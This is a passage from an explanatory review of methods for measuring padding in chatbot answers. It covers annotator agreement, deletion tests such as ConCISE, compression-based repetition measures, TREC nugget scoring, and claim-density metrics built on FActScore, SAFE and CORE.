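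*High Agreement and High Prevalence*, a paper on this problem, recommends a measure such as AC1 when one outcome accounts for more than about 60% of cases. Shaib and colleagues also treat AC1 as the more reliable figure and call the density label dependable. But in this example AC1 is high mainly because the editors agreed that 51 texts did not have the fault. They agreed on only one of the four texts that at least one of them marked, which is more relevant to a developer who wants to find padding.

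The rarity of the label doesn't explain the third editor's disagreement with the other two. In both pairs that included this editor, the label applied to about half of the texts, and agreement was low on both measures, with kappas of 0.04 and 0.08 and AC1s of 0.23 and 0.30. The third editor evidently called text low in density much more readily. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against interpreting AC1 with the usual scale for kappa, so the whole group's AC1 of 0.55 may not mean moderate agreement, as a kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 would.

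The editors agreed more about where the faults were than about what to call them. When the researchers ignored the labels and compared only the highlighted text in the articles, the overlap between pairs of editors ranged from 0.64 to 0.80. But the method gives a perfect score when neither editor highlights anything, which raises these figures.

Shaib and colleagues then tested which labels predicted an editor's verdict that a whole text was slop. Low density was a significant predictor for news articles, which averaged 871 words. For answers to search queries, the strongest predictors were factual errors and poor structure, and density was not significant. The researchers suggest this is because the answers were short, averaging about 55 words. The answers also provided less data, with only 192 highlighted spans compared with 1,520 in the articles, so this result doesn't show that readers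 tolerate padding in short answers.

Language models were poor at finding the passages the editors had highlighted. The researchers gave GPT-5, released in 2025, the same guide as the editors. Only 14% of the text it highlighted matched the editors' highlights, and it found 11% of the text they had marked. Providing up to five examples made little difference. When the researchers asked about density alone, the figures were 26% and 8%. Qwen-7B, a much smaller model they trained for the task, did better, at 32% and 30%, but still missed most of the marked text. Newer models may do better, but a developer should compare a model's labels with human ones before using them to calculate a padding share.

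### When extra text helps the reader

People who agree on what each part of an answer does may still disagree about which functions count as padding. Poddar and colleagues consider additional information, such as the remark that Paris is a centre of art and culture, helpful but unnecessary. They argue that models should include little of it by default because users can ask for more. But OpenAI's Model Spec counts similar remarks about France as a violation.

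Research on what readers want is mixed. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (2026) cites studies in which too much information, even when correct, made people work harder and impaired their decisions. Borisov and colleagues cite evidence that users often prefer short answers for simple tasks.

On technical questions, however, people may like answers with a lot of extra material. *When LLMs Over-Answer* (2026) compared model answers with accepted human answers to questions about hardware description languages, which engineers use to design circuits. It flagged 65.7% of the model answers as redundant, compared with 4.4% of the human answers. The model answers were often redundant because they offered several alternative solutions. These percentages don't show how much of each answer was redundant. The model answer was still preferred for readability on 58.3% of the questions, and the human answer on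 35.1%. But a readable answer isn't necessarily useful, and 49% of the model answers left out part of the accepted answer.

A chatbot could also show background only when the user wants it. In *U-Lens* (2026), a study of a tool that helps people judge uncertain claims in long answers, some participants suggested putting background in a side note or pop-up window. One wanted to see a little information first and reveal more if necessary. A long explanation that would be padding in the main answer might be useful if users could choose whether to open it.

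Another way to handle disputed categories is to ask readers about each span. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) describes a method in which people highlight the parts of an answer they like in green and the parts they dislike in red, then explain why. They can use both colours on the same words, for instance if a passage is useful but too long. A developer could combine these highlights with function labels to see which kinds of additional information readers want. This would take several readers per answer, because readers differ in what they need.

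Conversational text is a different problem because a reply's main purpose may be conversational when the user wants support. Human counsellors often say only "uh-huh" or "I see" to keep a client talking. Such a reply contains almost no information, and an annotator using Poddar and colleagues' scheme would probably label all of it conversational. A measure that counts conversational text as padding would then score the reply as 100% padding, even though removing it would take away the sign that the counsellor is listening.

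*When Less Is More* (Qi, 2026) tested whether models give these brief replies where human counsellors did. Qi selected moments in counselling dialogues where the counsellor had replied briefly, 284 in Chinese and 300 in Japanese, and asked models for the next reply. GPT-5.4, a leading model in April 2026, never gave a brief acknowledgement unless the prompt asked for one. Its Chinese replies averaged 132 characters, compared with about 5 for the counsellors. When Qi told it to prioritise brief replies while the client was describing feelings or experiences, it gave them 97% of the time in Chinese and 82% in Japanese.

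Two LLM judges then scored the replies for comprehensiveness, professionalism, authenticity and safety. In Chinese, GPT-5.4 averaged 2.23 out of 2.25 for its long replies and 0.41 for its brief ones, while the counsellors' replies scored 0.46. On a separate five-point scale for the risk of interrupting the client, GPT-5.4's score fell from 3.62 for long replies to 0.10 for brief ones. Replies therefore scored higher on quality for including content at moments when the counsellors had chosen to leave it out.

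Qi did not ask clients or counselling experts to rate the replies, so the study doesn't show that the brief ones helped more. It also included only moments when a counsellor had been brief. Qi warns that saying "Hmm" repeatedly may irritate a client.

Longer supportive replies also contain text that a padding measure might penalise. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had annotators label phrases in 290 human and 303 model replies to people seeking support on Reddit (*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*). The ten labels included paraphrasing (restating what the person said) and validation (reassuring them that their feelings are reasonable). At least 97% of each model's replies contained paraphrasing, and at least 90% contained validation. In a factual answer, an annotator might call paraphrasing redundant and validation conversational.

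Other people rated the model replies as more empathic than the human ones, with averages of about 4.2 and 3.7. This doesn't show that the paraphrasing helped, because the ratings were for whole replies and 91% of the human replies also contained paraphrasing. Most of the model replies followed the same sequence of tactics. To find out whether the paraphrases were padding, researchers could remove them and ask people to rate the replies again.

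## Testing how much text can be deleted without loss

Removing text and checking what is lost can measure any kind of padding, not only paraphrases in supportive replies. In a deletion test, a person or a language model shortens an answer as far as its meaning allows, and a separate check confirms that the short version has lost nothing. The result is

removable share = 1 − (words in the shortened answer / words in the original answer).

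Cutting answer P down to answer D shortens it from 39 words to 13, so two thirds of P was removable. Labelling the spans gave the same figure, but required first deciding that greetings, vague hedging and recaps all count as padding. The deletion test replaces that decision with a check of whether removing each piece of text changes the meaning. It also doesn't require anyone to write a minimal answer in advance.

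Like the padding share, the removable share can't reveal missing content, so the thinned answer T would do well.

The result also depends on how terse the short version may be. Even D could shrink to "Boil 10 minutes, cool in cold water 5", which has 8 words. By that standard 38% of D is removable, although few readers would call D padded or prefer the shorter version. A fair comparison applies the same rule to every answer, such as requiring the short version to use complete sentences.

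### How ConCISE automates the test

Ghafari, Kol and colleagues (2025), in *ConCISE*, had language models do both the shortening and the checking. The researchers work at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia and wanted a measure that needs no reference answers. They call an answer concise if removing any word would harm its meaning or accuracy, which is close to Zhang and colleagues' definition of verbosity turned round. Their method has five steps:

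1. **Abstractive summary:** the model restates the main ideas in new words.
2. **Extractive summary:** it copies out the most relevant sentences unchanged.
3. **Word removal:** it deletes every non-essential word from the original.
4. **Check:** a model answers yes or no to whether each version keeps the original meaning and all the named entities, such as dates and places.
5. **Average:** a formula compares the length of each version with the original and averages the three results.

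For answer P, the three versions might look like this:

| Version | Text | Words | Share kept | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstractive summary | "Give the egg 10 minutes' boiling, then 5 in cold water." | 11 | 28% | 72% |
| Extractive summary | "Generally speaking, boil it for 10 minutes, then cool it in cold water for 5." | 15 | 38% | 62% |
| Word removal | "Boil it for 10 minutes, then cool it in cold water for 5." | 13 | 33% | 67% |
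| Average | | 13 | 33% | 67% |

The extractive summary keeps "Generally speaking" because it can drop only whole sentences.

The printed formula is ambiguous about which of the last two columns is the score. It averages three terms of the form

1 − (|*A*| − |*X*|) / |*A*|,

where |*A*| is the number of words in the answer. Each term simplifies to |*X*|/|*A*|, so everything depends on the meaning of |*X*|. The paper defines it as the difference in length between the original and the shortened version. The score is then the share removed, and P gets 0.67. If |*X*| is instead the length of the shortened version, the score is the share kept, and P gets 0.33.

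The share kept fits the name better, because a measure of conciseness should be high for answers with little to cut. It also fits the results, in which scores rise with human ratings on a scale where 5 means very concise. But the paper sets |*X*| to zero when a "shortened" version is longer than the original, which makes sense only for the share removed. If |*X*| were the share kept, an answer that the model failed to shorten would get the worst possible score. A developer who wants the share kept should set it to 1 in such cases.

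Ghafari and colleagues do not say how to handle shortened versions that fail the check. They describe the method as needing a single model call, but shortening and checking have separate prompts, so it is unclear whether failed checks affected the published scores. One sensible rule would be to discard failed versions and report how many there were.

The check can also reject a shortened reply that removes only padding. If a model shortened the Model Spec's 35-word reply about the capital of France to "Paris", the short version should fail because it omits the names "France" and "Western Europe". The prompt for shortening includes the user's question, but the prompt for checking doesn't, so a model following the checking prompt has no reason to treat the extra facts as irrelevant. ConCISE is therefore better suited to finding repetition and wordy phrasing than facts that nobody asked for.

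### Would counting words work as well?

To test the method, the researchers used WikiEval, a set of questions and answers based on 50 Wikipedia pages. GPT-4o rewrote each answer with filler and repetition but no new facts. Three people rated the answers for conciseness from 1 to 5 and chose the more concise answer in each pair. As baselines, the researchers asked a language model to score conciseness directly and to pick the more concise of two answers.

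| Method | Rank correlation with human ratings | Agreement with human choices |
|---|---|---|
| ConCISE with GPT-4o | 0.628 | 90% |
| ConCISE with Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.537 | 94% |
| ConCISE with Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.518 | 94% |
| ConCISE with Mistral Large 2 | 0.473 | 94% |
| Direct score from a language model | −0.108 | not applicable |
| Direct choice by a language model | not applicable | 39% |

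The correlations are Spearman coefficients, which compare two rankings. A value of 1 means the rankings have the same order, and 0 means they have no relation. ConCISE clearly beat both baselines, but both were weak. Random guessing would agree with the human choice in about half the pairs, so 39% is strangely poor for a model told to choose the more concise answer.

The baselines did not include a plain word count. GPT-4o was told to make each padded version "notably longer", so the shorter answer in a pair was presumably almost always the original. Always choosing the shorter answer would then agree with the raters whenever they chose the original, and could easily match ConCISE's 94%. Length alone would probably also correlate with the ratings, since the set mixed ordinary answers with much longer padded ones.

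The study therefore doesn't show that ConCISE can do anything a word count can't. The method might be useful for telling a long, informative answer from a padded one, but testing this would require pairs of answers in which length doesn't reveal which one is padded.

### When the shortened version loses something

The shortening model often drops necessary details, and the check often misses the loss. When both happen, the test counts those details as padding.

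*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they summarised. Most models stated findings more broadly than the originals did, even when told to be accurate. GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Shortening "the drug helped adults in one small trial" to "the drug helps" cuts it from eight words to three, and a deletion test that accepted the change would wrongly count 62.5% of the original as padding.

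Trukhina and Vashkelis (2026), in *Compress the Context, Keep the Commitments*, illustrate a similar loss with an invented conversation about a holiday in Lisbon. The traveller rules out a rental car, heavy nightlife and distant lodging. A short summary lists the traveller's interests but omits all three exclusions and the neighbourhoods the traveller had chosen, Baixa and Chiado. A check for missing named entities would catch the neighbourhoods but not the exclusions, which contain no names.

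Language models are also much better at noticing added text than missing text. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked what was missing. GPT-4o's average F1 score was 42%, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 71%. When the researchers inserted foreign lines and asked three models to find them, F1 was about 99.5% for poems and at least 86% for code changes. They suspect models miss deletions because attention works by looking up pieces of text, and a deletion leaves nothing to look up. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised performance by 35.7% on average.

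This resembles ConCISE's check, which also places the original beside the shortened version. The original documents averaged 2,700 tokens, though, far more than most chatbot answers, and models have improved since. But Fu and colleagues also found that models did worse when fewer lines were missing. A good shortening model drops only an occasional detail, which may be the hardest loss to spot.

In the more recent *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed, added or altered a fact in clinical notes. An LLM judge read the consultation transcript and scored the note. Across eight versions of the judge, the damaged note scored below the intact one 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, when a fact had been removed.

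Asking the judge to look for missing information, or to vote eight times, helped little. Detection improved more when a model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method flagged 36.9% of notes with omissions and 6.2% of complete ones. Among the eight ordinary judges, the best one with a similar false-alarm rate flagged 8.3% of notes with omissions and 6.5% of complete ones. The new method still missed almost two thirds of the notes with omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians also missed most omissions, catching only about a quarter to a third of those in drafted patient messages.

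*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) takes a less direct approach. It changes a detail in the source, such as "nearly three quarters" of primary schools performing well to "two thirds", and measures how much the summary's probability under a language model drops. The probability should drop noticeably if the summary mentions the figure, and less if it omits it.

The researchers tested the new method on 80 pairs of summaries. In each pair, one summary included a given fact and the other left it out. The facts included reasons, qualifications and quantities, which a model might drop when shortening text. A method's score was the probability that it ranked a randomly chosen incomplete summary as more suspect than a randomly chosen complete one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best conventional method, which read the text for the missing fact, scored 0.64, and the new one scored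 between 0.76 and 0.83, depending on the model. But the new method's score fell to about 0.6 after the researchers subtracted the effect of harmless rewording, so part of its signal came from wording rather than meaning.

Of ConCISE's three versions, the one made by word removal may be the easiest to check because it leaves an exact record of what the model deleted. A checker can judge whether the reader needed each deleted phrase. Models are better at this than at finding what is missing from a text. Summaries leave no such record because they reorganise the text or replace its wording.

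### Automatic measures of repetition

Simple programs can look for one kind of removable text, redundancy, without shortening anything. The most basic method counts repeated n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. A formula from *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) gives the repeated share of a text as

1 − (number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams).

An answer made up of D written twice would have 23 four-word runs, 13 of them distinct, so its repeated share would be 43%. P scores 0% even though its 14-word recap repeats the cooking instructions, because the longest run of words the recap shares with the rest of the answer is "10 minutes". Models in 2019 often repeated themselves word for word, but chatbots now tend to repeat themselves in new words, which this measure misses.

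Comparing the meanings of sentences can find some paraphrased repetition. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a small model to convert each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. A sentence counts as redundant if its similarity to any earlier sentence exceeds 0.85, where 1 is the maximum. The researchers found that a lower threshold flagged sentences that weren't redundant, while a higher one found little except repeated wording. They checked the threshold on reasoning traces, so it may not suit final answers. Similarity scores can also mislead when a small difference matters. For example, "Boil it for 10 minutes" and "Boil it for 6 minutes" are nearly identical but give different instructions.

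A third method uses gzip, a common file-compression program. When gzip finds a string of characters that appeared earlier, it replaces the string with a short reference, so repetitive text shrinks more. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) divides the original size by the compressed size. A text of 1,000 bytes that shrinks to 400 has a ratio of 2.5, and a higher ratio means more repetition. Other researchers divide the compressed size by the original and would report 0.4, so a ratio is hard to interpret unless its definition is given.

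Text length affects the ratio even when the style of writing stays the same. One reason is that gzip adds at least 18 bytes of its own to every file. If it could halve the text itself in each case, the ratios would be:

| Original size (bytes) | Compressed size (bytes) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 + 18 = 68 | 1.47 |
| 1,000 | 500 + 18 = 518 | 1.93 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 + 18 = 5,018 | 1.99 |

Gzip can also compress a longer text more because there are more earlier strings to refer back to. The text-diversity study measured this effect on news articles, joining many texts into one file before compressing them. Full articles, averaging 452 words, had a compression ratio of 2.615, while their first three sentences, averaging 76 words, had a ratio of 2.369. After the researchers cut both sets to the same short length, the ratios were 2.268 and 2.274, so the apparent difference in repetition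 had come from length.

Cutting every text to the same length is a common way to control for length, but it works poorly for measuring padding. Recaps and closing offers of help usually come at the end of an answer, so the cut removes them before gzip can measure them. *SPA* (2026), a study of rewritten training texts, made this kind of cut, using exactly 100 words of each text.

Even when texts are similar in length, gzip doesn't consistently show that model writing is more compressible than human writing. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model texts of 466 to 489 words and found that the model texts compressed more. In longer documents, the gap widened after about 20 sentences, as the model texts became steadily more compressible and the human texts levelled off. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) found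 the opposite in its samples, with machine text shrinking to 58.7% of its original size and human text to 54.1%. Neither study measured padding, and their conflicting results suggest that the choice of texts and prompts can matter more than whether a human or a model wrote them.

Gzip also misses stock phrases that appear only once in an answer, such as "Great question!" Compressing many answers together, as in the text-diversity study, would reveal phrases that a model repeats across answers. A language model could also serve as the compressor, since it can predict familiar phrases without having seen them earlier in the text.

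*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) compared how well solutions to competition mathematics problems compressed before and after they were shortened. A typical solution of 2,100 characters compressed to about 5.3% of its size. After a model rewrote it as briefly as possible, it had 590 characters and compressed to about 9.5% of its new size. The rewriting had removed predictable phrases such as "Let us consider", so the remaining text was harder to compress per character. But the total compressed size also fell, by about half on these figures (the paper reports 40%). If the rewriting had removed only text that the model could predict perfectly, the total would have stayed almost the same. Some of the unpredictable material it removed may have been only wording, and some may have been steps that a student would need.

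Measures like these also agree poorly with expert readers. Shaib and colleagues measured repetition with the gzip ratio and combined it with other automatic measures to predict which texts editors would call slop. Their best set of features, which described grammar, was only modestly better than guessing. One passage that all three editors marked as repetitive shows part of the difficulty. It came from a news article that mentioned a "secret" code just beneath the sell-by date and later included an instruction to find the code near the sell-by date. The two mentions share no run of four words if "sell-by" counts as one word.

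### Repetition that readers need

Removing repeated text may make an answer worse even when it preserves the meaning. Ghafari and colleagues give the disclosures that financial regulators require and explanations in teaching as examples of text that looks redundant but has a purpose. A pupil who didn't follow an explanation the first time may understand it when the teacher puts it another way. A summary at the top of a long report repeats what follows, but may be the only part that a busy reader sees. P's recap serves no such purpose because it comes immediately after a 13-word instruction.

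Repetition is also common in working documents. In the clinical notes that Fox and colleagues used, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place, and the proportion was higher among the important details they expected an automated note-taker to get wrong. The repeated statement was usually under a different heading; a doctor's finding, for example, might appear in both the examination record and the overall assessment. Deleting either mention would lose no information from the note as a whole, but a colleague who read only the section it was deleted from would miss the finding.

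A deletion test that checks only whether the meaning survives would count required disclosures, summaries and deliberate restatements as padding. To avoid this error, evaluators can mark these passages before shortening begins and report their length separately. In teaching, the value of a second explanation depends on the pupil, so a more direct test is to give some readers the full answer and others the shortened one, then compare how well the two groups can use what they read.

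## Counting distinct claims per word

Another way to detect padding is to measure density, which is low when an answer uses many words to convey little. This takes five steps:

1. Split the answer into claims that a reader could check separately.
2. Merge claims that repeat each other, wherever they appear in the answer.
3. Drop claims that don't help with the question.
4. Drop false claims.
5. Divide the number of remaining claims by the number of words in the whole answer.

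As a formula,

density = distinct, relevant, true claims / all words in the answer.

The words that expressed the dropped claims stay in the denominator, so repetition, digressions and errors all lower the density.

A program that splits the padded egg answer P into claims might find six. Three are the required claims about boiling for 10 minutes, cooling in cold water and waiting 5 minutes. The other three are the remark that boiling can depend on many factors and the recap's statements that 10 minutes of boiling works and that cooling should follow.

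| Steps completed | Claims left in P | Claims per word |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting only | 6 | 0.154 |
| Splitting and merging | 4 | 0.103 |
| Splitting, merging and dropping irrelevant claims | 3 | 0.077 |

The complete answer D has a density of 0.231. Merging and dropping claims therefore lowers P's density from two thirds of D's to one third of it. Without a check for false claims, an error can raise an answer's density. Adding the false sentence "The shell will dissolve." to D would raise its density to 0.235 if the claim were counted, but lower it to 0.176 if the claim were excluded.

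Density clearly separates P from D, but it doesn't separate D from the thinned answer T, which scores 0.200, so a developer also needs to measure coverage.

### Nuggets with a length allowance

Researchers scored answers for both content and length long before chatbots. In 2003 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs an evaluation series called the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), piloted a method for questions such as "Who is Colin Powell?" As Voorhees explains in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, human assessors listed "information nuggets", facts that they could clearly judge as present in or absent from an answer. They marked some nuggets as vital, meaning that a good answer had to include them. Assessors credited each nugget only once per answer, so repeating it added no credit.

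Recall was the share of vital nuggets that an answer contained. Voorhees also wanted to measure precision, the share of an answer's content that was on the list, but assessors in a trial found it unworkable to count everything an answer said. It is hard to say, for instance, how many concepts there are in "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'". The pilot used length instead. Each matched nugget, vital or not, earned an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces. With *L* as the answer's length and *A* as its total allowance,

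precision = 1 if *L* ≤ *A*, and otherwise 1 − (*L* − *A*) / *L*.

The second expression simplifies to *A*/*L*, which is 100 times the number of matched nuggets per character, so precision measures density when an answer exceeds its allowance. Precision is capped at 1, so shortening an answer below its allowance doesn't improve its score. Non-vital nuggets add to the allowance but not to recall, so including one neither raises nor lowers the score if it is reasonably short.

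The final score combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F = (β² + 1)*PR* / (β²*P* + *R*),

where a larger β gives more weight to recall. The pilot set β to 5, and TREC used 3 the following year. The table applies the method to the egg answers with β = 3, treating the three required claims as vital nuggets. It compares TREC's allowance with one of 20 characters per nugget.

| Answer | Characters | Recall | F with 100 per nugget | F with 20 per nugget |
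|---|---|---|---|---|
| D (complete, no padding) | 45 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| P (complete, padded) | 173 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| T (thinned) | 19 | 33% | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Unlike density, this score puts T far below D. But TREC's allowance does not penalize P, because an answer with three nuggets is allowed 300 characters. An allowance has to suit the kind of answer. The YapScore counts every character beyond the minimal answer, whereas a slightly generous allowance has the advantage of letting a model write in full sentences without penalty.

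The choice of β also affects how much padding matters. Among the eight systems in the pilot, one that averaged 165 characters per answer ranked fourth with β at 5, and one that averaged 1,237 ranked sixth. When Voorhees lowered β, the shorter system came first and the longer one last. Rankings from two assessors working separately differed only in the order of one close pair of systems. Assessors were less consistent on single answers. Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* describes 13 pairs of entries with identical answers to 64 questions. Assessors scored up to 12 of the questions differently within a pair, although the average scores never differed by more than 0.012.

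*Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) describes how TREC has since revived the method with language models. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) explains the new system, AutoNuggetizer. A model writes the nuggets, labels each one "vital" or "okay", and marks whether an answer supports it fully, partially or not at all. The scores measure recall, so using them to detect padding requires adding a length allowance or dividing by length.

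### From nuggets to atomic facts

Language models also made it practical to list every claim in an answer, which TREC's assessors had found too difficult. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) divided biographies into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each. A typical ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 of them. InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, drafted the list of facts, and human annotators corrected it. Other annotators then compared each fact with Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. The FActScore is the share of facts that are supported.

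This score measures accuracy and weights every fact equally, so a short biography can score well while leaving out something important. In one example, a model wrote that Mary I of England lost her place in the line of succession but left out how she regained it and became queen. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the average number of facts alongside the score.

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator of 2024, builds on FActScore. It rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone, removes irrelevant facts, and checks the rest with Google searches. Its score, F1@K, gives credit for both accuracy and detail. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, use the same score for their own evaluator. If an answer has *C* claims, of which *S* are supported, then

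precision = *S*/*C*,

recall = the smaller of *S*/*K* and 1, and

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

or 0 if no claim is supported. *K* is the number of supported claims that counts as enough.

With *K* = 3, D scores 1 and T scores 0.5, so F1@K detects the thinned answer. But P also scores 1 after the merging and dropping steps, because the formula doesn't include word count. Density has the opposite problem, since it detects the padding in P but not the thinning in T.

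The result also depends on how evaluators choose *K*. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims in all the tested models' answers to the same kind of question. If every model started adding unnecessary facts, *K* would rise and the same concise answer would score lower. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* avoids this by taking *K* from the reference answer to each question. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) calls *K* "semi-arbitrary" and reports the number of supported claims directly. That count shows how detailed an answer is, but it can be the same for a padded answer and a dense one.

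Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* that SAFE's relevance check is unnecessary, because they saw no completely irrelevant statements in recent models' answers. Song and colleagues found that the check sometimes removes facts it should keep. Measuring padding still needs some check of this kind, because a reply about the capital of France that praises the country's food and art may be accurate and on topic, and would have a high claim density if all its claims counted.

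### Why false claims should not count

Min and colleagues' figures show how much errors can distort density. The table shows the average number of facts in each model's biographies divided by the average number of words, first for all facts and then for supported facts only. The last column is an estimate because it multiplies averages. The researchers also did not merge repeated facts.

| Model | Words | Facts | Facts per word | Supported facts | Supported facts per word |
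|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 110.6 | 26.3 | 0.24 | 42.5% | 0.10 |
| ChatGPT | 154.5 | 34.7 | 0.22 | 58.3% | 0.13 |
| PerplexityAI | 151.0 | 40.8 | 0.27 | 71.5% | 0.19 |

InstructGPT seems slightly denser than ChatGPT until its errors and irrelevant facts drop out, after which ChatGPT is about 30% denser.

These models date from 2022 and 2023. Later models make fewer errors, but their longer answers still tend to be less accurate. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and varied only the length they requested. They checked each fact against Wikipedia and, if that failed, against Google search results. The share of supported facts fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at about 500. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

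The researchers tested three possible causes:

- **Errors leading to more errors.** They changed facts in the opening sentence of each biography, such as the date of birth, and had GPT-4o continue from there. The rest of the biography was as accurate as before, with 91.2% of facts supported compared with 90.8%. An unsupported fact made the next one slightly more likely to be unsupported, but the effect went no further.
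- **Difficulty with long texts.** They asked for a 200-word section on the person's career after a section on another topic. Extending the earlier section from 100 words to about 400 barely changed the accuracy of the career section, which went from 92.5% to 92.3%.
- **Running out of reliable facts.** They compared 400 words on a single topic with 200 words on each of two topics. Both versions covered the same topics at the same total length, but the two-topic version was between 2.3 and 2.9 percentage points more accurate.

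Zhao and colleagues conclude that the third cause, which they call "facts exhaustion", is the main one. A model can fill a short answer with the facts it has learned best, but a longer answer on the same topic requires details it has learned less reliably. In one 100-word biography, GPT-4o correctly wrote that an Indian judge became a chief justice in 2010, but the 200-word version gave the year as 2009. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment can't show directly what the model has learned. Some of the decline may also come from how the facts were checked, since a true but obscure detail is less likely to appear in Wikipedia or in a few search results.

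In these biographies, counting unsupported claims would overstate density by about 6% at 100 words and by just over 10% at 500, making long answers look a little better than they are. The distortion is small for a fairly accurate model, but it would be largest for a model that filled the extra space with guesses.

### How finely to split a claim

The choice of program for splitting answers into claims can affect claim density much more than errors do. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) compared four such programs, including their own, Claimify, on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. All four used the same version of GPT-4o, so the differences came from the methods and their prompts.

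| Program | Claims found | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable details captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% |

DnD found 3.7 times as many claims as VeriScore, so the same answers would appear 3.7 times as dense with DnD. VeriScore missed many details, which explains some of the difference. But SAFE found 84% more claims than Claimify while capturing almost the same share of the checkable details. SAFE also turned most of the opinions and other uncheckable material into claims, while Claimify left most of it out.

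Splitting a sentence into claims has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". It divides easily into one claim about each state, but a program could also extract "At least one state has implemented a plastic bag ban" and even "California exists". Song and colleagues found that SAFE does something similar in practice. From a text about Longwood House, it extracted the claims that the house is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best in the world. The last claim contains the other three. A 12-word sentence stating it would have a density of 0.33 if we count four claims, which is higher than D's, but only 0.08 if we count one.

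People also split text somewhat differently than programs do. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* reports that models divided answers into two or three more claims than human annotators did. A density figure therefore means little on its own, and comparisons are fair only if the same program, with the same model and prompt, splits all the answers.

A limit on the number of claims can distort comparisons of density. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, used a prompt that tells the model to ignore introductory remarks and repeated points, which suits a measure of density. But the prompt also asks for 8 to 15 claims, with a maximum of 20. That is reasonable for measuring how many of an answer's claims survive in a shorter version, which is the paper's purpose. If the same prompt were used to measure density, a 400-word answer with 40 claims would score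 no higher than a 400-word answer with 20. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) had the same problem with a keyword count. Nearly every answer reached the limit, so the density ranking was the length ranking in reverse.

### Filtering out repeated and trivial claims

Merging repeated claims requires comparing claims across the whole answer. Metropolitansky and Larson removed duplicates only within each sentence, which eliminated 452 of 73,681 claims. That was enough for their purposes, but it would miss P's recap, which is in a separate sentence from the instructions. Splitting an answer into claims can also create duplicates. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), which scores claim lists for uniqueness, gives the example of "Microsoft and Google released AI chatbots". A program might list one claim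 about Microsoft, one about Google and a redundant third about both.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, developed a filter for repeated and trivial claims after noticing that both could inflate accuracy scores. A model could get a perfect score for a biography of Joe Biden by writing "Biden is a human" ten times. Their filter works on the list of claims that any other program has extracted:

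1. Someone writes a list of statements that would be true of almost any subject. For biographies, these might be that the person exists, breathes and is famous.
2. A language model estimates the probability *p* of each extracted claim, given those statements. The claim's weight is −log *p*, so a claim that anyone could have guessed has a weight near zero.
3. Another model checks each pair of claims to see whether one follows from the other.
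4. An optimisation program selects the claims with the highest total weight, never keeping two if one follows from the other.

From the four claims about Longwood House, the filter could keep only one, and the weights would favour the fullest.

To test the filter, Jiang and colleagues trained a small model, Mistral-7B, to write either trivial or repetitive biographies. They then compared the FActScores of these biographies with those of the model's ordinary ones.

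| Type of biography | FActScore | FActScore with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |

The worst biographies had the best scores before filtering. Applying the filter reversed the order but changed the score for ordinary biographies little. It had a larger effect on ordinary answers to medical questions, whose SAFE accuracy score fell from 83.4% to 71.3%, so the claims it removed were more often true than the ones it kept. The removed claims may have been obvious, but some could have been basic facts that a patient would want to know.

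These results concern accuracy, and the study did not test whether filtered claims measure padding better. The test biographies were also much worse than typical chatbot writing. Filtering should still help measure density, since it would discard P's remark about "many factors" if the list of obvious statements for cooking included something similar.

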